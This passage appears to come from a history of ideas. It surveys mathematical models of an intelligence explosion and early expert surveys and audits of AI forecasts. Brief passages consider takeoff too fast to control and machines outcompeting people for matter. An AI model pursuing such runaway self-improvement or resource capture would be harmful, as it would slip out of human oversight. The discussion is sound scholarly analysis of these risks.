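### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

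Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a machine that solves problems about as well as a human scientist. Training the first one would be expensive, but its owners could copy what it had learned into a second machine for very little. He described what follows with two equations:

dC/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = aC

C is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI. Under the first equation, money buys machine researchers, and each dollar buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. Under the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff assumed that people alone would double x every four years, which puts the constant a at about 0.17.

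C reaches infinity for any positive R, and the size of R affects only when. An R of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. C then reaches infinity in four to five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth, a little over twenty-one.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the whole community, would then have cost $100 billion, but about $100 million forty years later. If people kept spending $10 million a year, they would reach the "infinity point" eleven years after that. He expected the equations to fail before then, because they hold only if engineers keep finding new technologies to replace the old ones, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. But he thought the community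 would very likely grow at least a hundredfold. He compared the effect to giving mankind relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, left out the money. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, so that speed V is e^W, where W is the world's knowledge. He then tried three sources of knowledge:

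- If a fixed number of people produce it, W grows steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law.
- If computers produce it in proportion to their speed, V reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If people and computers both contribute, V at first follows Moore's law and then leaves it for infinity.

The third version is the most realistic, and it is surprisingly abrupt. In it, computers that had been doubling in speed every two years become infinitely fast exactly two years after they start contributing as much knowledge as people do.

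Moravec thought his first assumption was too optimistic, since a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete instead of adding to it. He therefore tried a weaker one, that a computer's speed is only proportional to knowledge, which makes growth exponential. If the number of computers is also proportional to knowledge, their total power grows as the square of knowledge, and the equations again produce a singularity. He did not yet know where between these two cases the singularity first appears.

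Four years later, Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed that any exponent above 1 makes capability infinite in finite time, though it takes longer as the exponent approaches 1. With growth starting at 10 percent a year, an exponent of 1.5 gives infinity in 20 years, 1.1 in 100 years and 1.01 in 1,000 years. The size of the exponent therefore matters more in practice than whether it is above 1, because an exponent of 1.01 would look like ordinary exponential growth for centuries. Moravec also found a narrow region between exponential growth and growth to infinity. If progress is proportional to A × (1 + log A), capability grows as an exponential of an exponential but never becomes infinite.

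Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" (2001) leads to the same kind of growth through a different argument. In Sandberg's reconstruction (*An overview of models of technological singularity*, 2009), knowledge speeds up technology and technology produces more knowledge, which alone would give a constant growth rate. Kurzweil then multiplied that rate by the available computing resources, which he assumed would grow exponentially. If those resources double every two years and knowledge grows by 1 percent this year, its growth rate will be 2 percent in two years and 32 percent in ten. The rate keeps rising but is always finite.

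Sandberg asked why computing resources should follow a fixed schedule. If more knowledge also made people richer and better able to build computers, those resources would grow with knowledge, and the model would reach infinity like the others. Kurzweil discussed this with Moravec and Vinge, and thought an exponent above 1 was hard to justify. He argued that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, while the number of users adds an exponent of 1, which gives A log A, the region Moravec had found. Kurzweil also doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. That is a good reason to expect every such curve to bend eventually, though it can fit well for a long time first.

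### What the models leave out

Set side by side, the models differ mainly in what their builders put inside the loop:

| Model | What feeds back | What follows a fixed schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | Researchers make computing cheaper, and money buys more machine researchers | Spending | Infinite at a finite date |
| Moravec, 1999 | Knowledge makes computers faster, and computers produce knowledge | Human research | Infinite at a finite date |
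| Kurzweil, 2001 | Knowledge improves technology, and technology produces knowledge | Computing resources | An exponential of an exponential |
| Hanson's machine workers | Output buys more machine workers | Technology | Exponential, but much faster than today |

Sandberg concluded that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. He noted that some economists had chosen equations that exclude this result because they considered infinite knowledge impossible. He thought that was a mistake. The equations for gravity also contain infinities, which physicists treat as a sign of where a theory stops applying rather than a reason to reject it. But he warned that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to fit curves that have one.

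His most important finding was a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Solomonoff and Moravec had modelled more researchers and faster computers, but nobody had modelled Good's original idea of a mind that thinks better than its designers and can therefore design a mind that thinks better still.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, set out Good's idea so that an opponent would have to say which premise is false. He used three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

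1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these long periods to keep the argument cautious. He thought human-level AI was unlikely within thirty years but more likely than not by 2100. Each step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban.

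For premise 1, Chalmers relied on brain emulation and on the fact that evolution had produced intelligence without foresight. Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as a learning algorithm, a better version should soon produce AI+. Human reproduction, by contrast, creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers answered that emulated researchers working at high speed would help people find a method they could improve.

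Chalmers defended premise 3 with an argument that repeats one step. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than its creator, by some amount δ. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, and AI₂ can do the same, enough repetitions lead to AI++. This requires what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine and for perhaps a hundred generations. But it is the same claim as step 5 of Good's argument, and Chalmers still had to show that it is true.

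Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was thin. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing was designing a calculating machine, not a mind more capable than his own, and he drew on many other people's work. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, his term for a way the feedback itself might fail. In a 2012 reply to his critics, he again called the proportionality thesis the key issue.

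He considered two other kinds of obstacle:

- **Correlation:** the abilities that improve themselves may not be the ones people care about. A machine could become ever better at programming without becoming any better at making peace. Chalmers replied that a brilliant designer might still be able to build a separate machine with the missing ability.
- **Manifestation:** people or machines may be able to take the next step and not do it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

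Chalmers thought a decision to stop was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might prevent such research, they agreed it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

In 2012, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's paper, collected replies to it. In *Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict*, Hanson accepted that mental capacities would probably increase vastly within centuries. But he thought this followed from extending historical trends, so he saw little value in the added analysis. Extending trends does lead to a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about minds, but it doesn't address the question Chalmers most wanted to examine, which was whether individual machines would become more intelligent or only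 more numerous.

### What would explode?

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, also replied to Chalmers. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agreed with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis but thought it did not explain what would explode. He distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase rapidly, and imagined a society of minds living inside a computer.

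If a computer running simulated minds becomes a thousand times faster, the minds and their simulated surroundings speed up together. The inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks run faster too. People outside can follow events for a while by recording them and playing them back slowly, but they fall further behind. Eventually the events may look like noise to them, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random symbols. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

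The answer depends partly on where the extra computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, the machines convert a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and outsiders can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the machines keep converting more matter, and people have to compete with them for it and probably lose, so whether anyone perceives the machines' intelligence makes little practical difference. Hutter's question is a bigger problem for the equations, because a modeller who calls A "intelligence" but measures computing speed has described only a speed explosion.

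### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to fill the gap that Sandberg had found. He reduced the dispute with Hanson to the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is how much each round of an AI's thinking adds to the next when the AI uses the results to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind.

He went back to Fermi's nuclear pile, with a detail that he had not used in 2008. The pile doubled its output only every two minutes because 0.6 percent of its neutrons came out late, from the further decay of split atoms. Without those, each generation of neutrons would have been slightly smaller than the last. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used this to distinguish three outcomes for AI:

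- In a fizzle, k is below 1. Each gain takes exponentially more thinking, and even a million copies of a genius achieve little more than one.
- In a combustion, k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy. AI gradually speeds up growth, but no single machine matters much.
- In an explosion, k is far above 1 and the rounds are short. The AI rewrites its software or rents more computers, so it does not have to wait for anybody to build a chip factory.

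Yudkowsky's evidence against a fizzle came mainly from evolution. If better brains became exponentially harder to find, each step in human ancestry should have taken far longer than the one before. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also repeated his point about chimpanzees, adding that human brains are only about four times as large as theirs. He inferred that better brains had not become exponentially harder for natural selection to find, even though natural selection never became any cleverer, and that an AI that did become cleverer should therefore speed up. The inference is reasonable up to the human level, but the fossil record provides no evidence about how hard it is to go beyond it.

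Chess provided evidence for both sides. Each doubling of computing power lets a program look a little further ahead and adds a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, which suggests the fizzle. But programmers had also improved the software. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 95 percent against them. Yudkowsky's figure for Deep Blue seems to leave out its special chess chips, which Moravec had counted as equivalent to some 250 times that much computing power, so the software probably improved even more than Yudkowsky thought.

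The apparent fizzle also depends on the scale used to measure skill. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Progress that is linear in Elo is therefore exponential in the odds, and nothing about chess shows which is the true measure of skill. Chalmers had seen the same difficulty and could only ask for a measure that fits people's intuitions.

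Yudkowsky also listed evidence on the other side. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. The cases differ because their causes differ, so he wanted a single causal model that would fit them all, rather than have anyone pick one of these curves and apply it to AI.

To support his argument, Yudkowsky cited the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data may break as soon as the behaviour that produced it changes. Yudkowsky had once asked Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law kept the same slope after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that the law would keep going because of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards because faster engineers should produce a steeper slope, as he had told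 Hanson in 2008.

Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood thinking well enough to make the kind of prediction Fermi had made for his pile. He doubted that anyone could work out when an explosion would begin, and he could not say whether the period before superintelligence would last seconds or years. He thought people might establish the rough size of k by writing down possible curves of returns and rejecting those that contradict the historical record, but he left this as an open problem.

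### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom used a simpler formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise sharply at what he called the crossover, the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might be low around then, for several reasons. A project might be missing only one insight, or might already have far more hardware than good software needs. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb much of what people have written.

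When the machine supplies the effort, the formula becomes the earlier equation, dA/dt = kAʳ. If recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to ability, r is 0 and growth is linear. If it falls as ability rises, r is above 1. In Bostrom's example of this last case, constant human effort has been doubling a system's ability at regular intervals. Each doubling is a larger absolute gain than the one before, so recalcitrance must have been falling, and once the machine takes over the effort, its ability grows toward infinity. But human effort has rarely been constant. Bloom and colleagues found that it grew enormously in chip design, so recalcitrance there fell much less than constant effort would imply.

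The main objection to the formula is that nobody can measure design effort or recalcitrance. No unit of design effort covers a programmer, a new chip and an AI rewriting its own code, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. People can calculate recalcitrance only afterwards, by dividing the effort by the progress it produced, so any history fits the formula. The formula helps people see which assumptions they disagree about, but it gives no reason to expect a takeoff of days instead of decades.

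### Measuring algorithms

The best data from the period came from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for MIRI, which collected records of how fast software had improved at logic problems, planning problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, roughly half of that from hardware. Programs for one important kind of planning problem had doubled in speed about every year, while the winners of recent contests in solving logic problems had improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year.

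Grace's results undermined the idea that AI could improve only as fast as chips did, and so supported Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI could improve greatly without new hardware. But she also found that most improvements were small and formed fairly smooth curves, which fits Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights better than Yudkowsky's "sharp snaps". Neither finding gives a value for r, because Grace measured how much programs had improved but not how much effort went into them, and all of that effort was human.

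Later economists found a way to include the effort. Ord describes models in which A is the efficiency of AI software, so that a fixed stock of computers runs twice as many AI researchers when A doubles. Two things hold them back. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so output rises only with their number to the power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, by an amount β. The result is the familiar equation with

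r = 1 + λ − β

Growth runs away if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about half. With that λ, r is 1.2 if β is 0.4, and 0.8 if β is 0.8. The formula includes both Hanson's point that problems get harder and Yudkowsky's that the problem-solver improves, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Like Solomonoff's model, however, it counts researchers of fixed ability, and Ord calls the result a "labour explosion".

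### The time around the loop

Ord found that all equations of this kind share a hidden assumption that feedback is continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Real improvement comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. This growth is extremely fast, but capability remains finite after any number of years. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one year. If the generation time has any lower limit above zero, capability stays finite over any finite period, because the period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

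Ord proved that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only under two conditions:

- The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year do this, since they never add up to more than two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year do not.
- The gains must add up to more than any limit. They don't have to grow, and adding 1 in every round is enough.

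Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. For example, a machine whose rounds shorten too slowly will never reach infinity, even if its gains grow enormously with each round.

The arithmetic that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky used is mathematically valid, but it explicitly requires rounds of improvement that shrink towards zero, even though a chip factory takes time to build. Moravec's equations and Bostrom's example require the same thing implicitly. Chalmers's argument avoids this problem because it needs only a limited number of generations. Kurzweil preferred growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, which had looked like a narrow special case, but Ord considers it the default. Yudkowsky did consider generation time when he distinguished between prompt and delayed neutrons, and he concluded that an AI would prefer improvements that do not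 involve waiting for a factory.

Ord expects the rounds to reach a minimum length. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. He therefore suggests an explosion might have several phases. Progress would be exponential while people do the research, speed up as machines shorten the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds reach their minimum length, and finally level off.

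A finite explosion could still be too fast for anyone to control. If each round improves a system by 10 percent, monthly rounds make it about three times as capable after a year, while daily rounds make it about a quadrillion times as capable. Ord adds that speeding up today's progress tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of advances every year.

He also shows why measurements may give little warning. Growth that rises from 10 percent one month to 20 percent the next and 30 percent after that would never reach infinity if it continued in this way, although it looks like the start of a runaway. The choice of measure can mislead too. If a program's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, although it has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories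 to report their generation times, which are easier to define than intelligence.

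## Asking experts and checking old forecasts

The models of an intelligence explosion all depended on a number that nobody had measured. Timelines had a similar weakness, because once the hardware was fast enough, the arrival date depended on somebody's judgement about software. From about 2009, people in these debates increasingly asked whether anybody's judgement on such questions could be trusted. They surveyed experts, collected old predictions and checked how those had turned out.

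One reason to check old forecasts was that their dates were arriving. Yudkowsky had once planned to finish a seed AI by 2010, and the period in which Vinge expected superhuman intelligence had begun in 2005. Another reason was research on expert judgment. Philip Tetlock had spent two decades collecting forecasts from hundreds of political experts, and he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that many of them did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. LessWrong attracted readers who took such findings seriously.

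The Extropians had already shown some interest in checking forecasts. Hanson had proposed "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed claims and the price reflects how likely traders think a claim is. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the group's magazine, lists his article in issue 8 and a piece on a web version in issue 16. In March 2001, members of the Extropians list discussed searching its archives for bad predictions. Greg Burch, a lawyer and vice president of the Extropy Institute, reported on his own forecasts for 2000 to 2015, though barely a year of that period had passed. He thought he had been too optimistic about space, a little too cautious about computers, and right about medicine.

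### Two early polls

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes two earlier polls. In one, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with intelligence "at adult human level". The paper reports that 1% said ten years, 17% said twenty, 19% said fifty and 25% said more than fifty, but these figures add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, fewer than a third expected human-level AI within twenty years, so ordinary researchers were evidently more cautious than the famous optimists of the time.

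The other poll took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. The organisers asked participants for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than 50 years, another 50 said it would never happen, and nine expected it within 25 years.

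### Conferences, readers and interviews

Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed participants at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who wanted to build general AI directly. They published the results in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). Twenty-one people filled in a paper form that was not anonymous, and the response rate is unknown. The median dates for an even chance of success were:

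- 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old.
- 2040 for passing the Turing test.
- 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The answers differed greatly from those at AI@50, but the two polls were also different in almost every way. The people at AGI-09 had chosen to work on general AI, which few would do if they thought it impossible. They were also asked about particular tests, while the Dartmouth voters had to imagine a machine that could simulate every aspect of intelligence. So far the AGI-09 respondents look too cautious about the easier milestones. Language models could answer written school exams by the early 2020s, and one passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, although no machine has yet passed Kurzweil's much stricter version.

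Sandberg and Bostrom ran the next survey at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford in January 2011. Thirty-five people replied anonymously on paper, a response rate of 41 percent. They gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The medians were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The gap between the last two dates is much longer than the gap between the first two because respondents disagreed little about the earliest plausible date but greatly about how long a delay might last.

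Scott Alexander, who ran LessWrong's reader surveys, asked for a year such that the singularity was equally likely to come before or after it, assuming it happened at all. He told readers to leave the question blank if they thought the singularity was too unlikely. The median answer was 2067 in the 2009 survey, which 166 people took, and 2080 in the 2011 survey, which 1,090 people took. A quarter of the 2011 answers were 2050 or earlier, and a quarter were 2150 or later. Anyone who visited the site could take part, so Alexander had no response rate to report.

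The readers' median was thirty years later than that of the academics in Oxford. This is surprising, because Yudkowsky had founded the site and the question left out readers who thought the singularity would never come. Some readers probably took "singularity" to mean something well beyond human-level AI, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result counts against the idea that interest in the subject always produces early dates.

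Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who doubted much of MIRI's case, wanted to hear from AI researchers outside the community. In 2011 and 2012 he emailed questions to researchers and posted their replies. AI Impacts counts 37 people interviewed. Among those who gave a full set of numbers, the median years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI were 2025, 2035 and 2070. These medians leave out people who refused to predict a date, such as Pat Hayes and Alan Bundy, so the interviews are most useful for the reasons people gave.

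### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The best survey of the period tried to deal with selection bias by asking several kinds of expert the same questions. Vincent Müller, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a new term for a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which might have associated them with one side. They first asked which lines of research would contribute most, so that people would think about how to build such a machine before estimating when it would arrive.

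The groups were participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two linked Oxford conferences on general AI in 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred living AI authors with the most citations. Respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities. They then gave the chance that, within two or thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The medians were:

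| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| General AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
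| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The headline date of 2040 depends heavily on the general AI group, which had the earliest median and the highest response rate and supplied 42 percent of the replies. The median in each of the other three groups was 2048 or 2050. The mean of all the answers was 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none before 2012.

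These figures exclude people who clicked "never", who made up only 4 percent of respondents when the question was about a 50 percent chance but 16.5 percent when it was about a 90 percent chance. If Müller and Bostrom had counted "never" as later than every date, the median for a 90 percent chance would have moved beyond 2075. Some respondents also seem to have contradicted themselves, since nearly 18 percent said that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, yet most of them must have named a year by which they gave it an even chance.

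Missing replies were a bigger problem than answers of "never". Müller and Bostrom asked a hundred of the most-cited authors, and about fifteen named 2050 or earlier. If the 71 who didn't reply were mostly sceptics, the median of the whole group would have been far later. There is some reason to suspect they were, since Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI, refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire was biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed a sample of 28 non-respondents for an answer and got three, too few to settle the matter. The general AI group was more willing to reply, but its members knew Müller and Bostrom as the organisers of a conference they had just attended.

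The groups disagreed more about takeoff than about timelines. The date by which the general AI researchers thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving was only ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' date, but they put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI at 90 percent, compared with the authors' 50. None of the groups expected a hard takeoff. The median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance to a takeoff of two years or less, and even a two-year takeoff would count as soft.

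Answers to the opening question showed little agreement about methods. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, ahead of artificial neural networks with 40 percent, faster hardware with 37 and large datasets with 36. The language models that followed were built with the last three. None of the most-cited authors chose whole brain emulation, compared with 46 percent of the general AI group.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

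In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala examined predictions about AI made since 1950. They used a collection that the Singularity Institute had commissioned from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter. It contained 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

To compare them, Armstrong and Sotala had to turn each into a single year:

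- If a forecaster gave a range, they took its midpoint.
- If a forecaster named the year with a 50 percent chance, they took that year.
- If the source reported the opinions of several experts, they took the median expert's date.
- If a forecaster dated only a weaker or a superhuman machine, they used that date unchanged, since there were few such cases and roughly as many of each kind.

Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. This seems to confirm the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that forecasters favor such dates because they are soon enough to be exciting but far enough off to spare the forecaster embarrassment.

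A constant gap between the date of a forecast and the predicted arrival of AI is not always a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI needs one lucky discovery and that each year brings a 3.4 percent chance of it. The chance of success within the next twenty years is then about one half, and it will still be about one half ten years later if the discovery has not been made. But Moravec and Kurzweil could not use this defence, because a date predicted from a hardware trend should get one year closer every year.

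Armstrong and Sotala also compared experts with amateurs, and found that the two groups' predicted dates followed much the same pattern. They also could not distinguish current predictions from those whose dates had already passed. The comparison with amateurs casts more doubt on expert forecasts. If knowledge of AI improved people's forecasts, one would expect experts to agree with one another more closely than amateurs do, and they didn't. The other comparison has a built-in bias, since a person who predicted in 1990 that AI would take fifty years could not yet have been wrong in 2012, so the failed predictions were bound to include few long ones.

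None of this surprised Armstrong and Sotala, who had listed conditions under which psychologists find that experts do well. Experts improve when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts they have met before. A chess player learns within hours whether a plan was good, but someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive waits decades to find out and never gets a second try under the same conditions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should examine a forecaster's argument and assumptions rather than rely on the predicted date.

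### Just in time for the forecaster

Another suspicion was that people expect to be rescued from death just before they would otherwise die. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the best-known version in *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). His colleague Pattie Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would download their minds into computers. She compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched for every person.

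Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tended to predict that AI would arrive just before the end of their own lives. Where they could find a forecaster's age, they assumed a lifespan of eighty years and measured the gap between the expected year of death and the predicted arrival of AI. The predictions did not cluster just before the forecasters' eightieth birthdays.

This does not refute Maes, since she had studied predictions about uploading. People who hope to escape death have an obvious motive to expect uploading before they die, whereas human-level AI might arrive without saving anyone. But Brooks did not report how many people Maes had sampled or how she had found them, so Armstrong and Sotala's result is better evidence about forecasts of AI.

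### What AI Impacts corrected

AI Impacts later checked the collection and published a revised version. Its researchers removed duplicates and predictions that were not independent. They also objected to reducing each prediction to a single year, because someone who says that AI "will not arrive before 2030" has given a lower limit, not a best guess. AI Impacts therefore recorded the latest year by which a forecaster thought AI less likely than not to have arrived, and the earliest by which the forecaster thought it more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037, respectively.

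The revision supported some of the original findings. Predicted waits were similar before and after 2000, and they had almost no correlation with the forecaster's age (−0.017). The few predictions made before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, but Michie's larger poll suggests this was true only of people who chose to make a public prediction.

AI Impacts also estimated how much selection bias had shifted the predicted dates. People who volunteer a prediction probably expect AI sooner than people who answer a survey, and AI Impacts estimated this difference at less than a decade. It estimated that groups with reason to be optimistic, such as researchers working on general AI, predicted dates about two decades earlier than others did.

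These corrections show that the groups differ, but not which is right. Researchers may join a field because they are too optimistic about it, or because they correctly believe it is about to succeed. At the time, most readers took the gap as a reason to prefer the later dates. Since 2022, forecasts have generally moved towards the optimists' earlier dates.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained many predictions about everyday technology in 2009 and 2019, which could be checked sooner than forecasts of human-level AI for 2029 or 2045. In a 2010 essay, he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct.

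Armstrong recruited volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 independently. They found them about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered good for ten-year forecasts. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports a second round, in which more than half of the predictions were rated strongly wrong. The extra decade evidently gave events more time to diverge from Kurzweil's trends, rather than more time for short-term noise to average out.

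*Futurist predictions*, an audit of several futurists on the programmer Dan Luu's website, was harsher still, giving Kurzweil an accuracy of 7 percent. It attributed the errors to assuming that exponential progress must continue and to "rounding up" the facts in an optimistic direction. The three audits used different sets of predictions and different rules, so their scores do not measure the same thing. But the range from 7 to 86 percent shows how much a score depends on who interprets the predictions.

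An overall score also doesn't show which kinds of prediction failed. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader who had helped grade the predictions wrote that Kurzweil had mostly overestimated changes in hardware and biology and had done much better with software. His prediction of glasses that caption live speech came true late, but someone extending the 1999 trends in speech recognition would not have expected such glasses at all. The same was true of his prediction that massively parallel neural networks would be in wide use. His forecast of human-level AI fits the same pattern, since the part he got wrong was the price of computing.

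### The Extropians' forecasts of 1995

The Extropians left a smaller set of dated predictions. In 1995, issue 15 of their magazine carried a feature called "Future Forecasts". Reboil lists the seven people who took part:

- Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction novelist.
- Stephen Bridge, the president of Alcor, a company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them.
- Eric Drexler, whose books had made nanotechnology famous.
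- FM-2030, a futurist who had changed his name from Fereidoun Esfandiary.
- Mark Miller, a computer scientist.
- Max More, the magazine's editor.
- Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts.

*A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced two essays, and in one of them the writer Maxwell Tabarrok went back to these predictions. The seven had estimated when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when there would be "reproducing asteroid eaters", machines that mine asteroids and build copies of themselves from the material.

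Thirty-one years later, medicine has not stopped ageing and no machine has copied itself from raw materials in space. Any forecast that put either milestone before 2026 was therefore too early, and nobody can score the later ones yet. Both milestones also depended on progress outside computing. The asteroid machines would have needed either Drexler's nanotechnology or a lot of cheap space travel, and Burch, too, found that he had been most wrong about space.

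FM-2030 took his name from the year he would have turned 100. He expected that by then people would have an excellent chance of living forever. He died in 2000. His case closely fits Maes's pattern, but one example shows little about forecasters in general.

More soon became less willing to name years. In September 1998 a journalist wrote that futurists rarely worry about exactly how or when their predictions will come true. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson 1998) quotes More's complaint to the Extropians list that this misrepresented him. He had told the journalist that he would not predict when a major breakthrough in life extension would come, because it depended on other breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict accurately. That is a sound reason, and it applies equally to the estimates his own magazine had published three years earlier.

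A sample of seven people and two failed or unfinished technologies is weak evidence for or against forecasts of AI. It does show that people who were optimistic about AI in the 1990s were usually also optimistic about nanotechnology, space and ageing. A fair assessment of the Extropians would count the technologies that did not arrive as well as the fact that they took AI seriously early.

### Wide intervals

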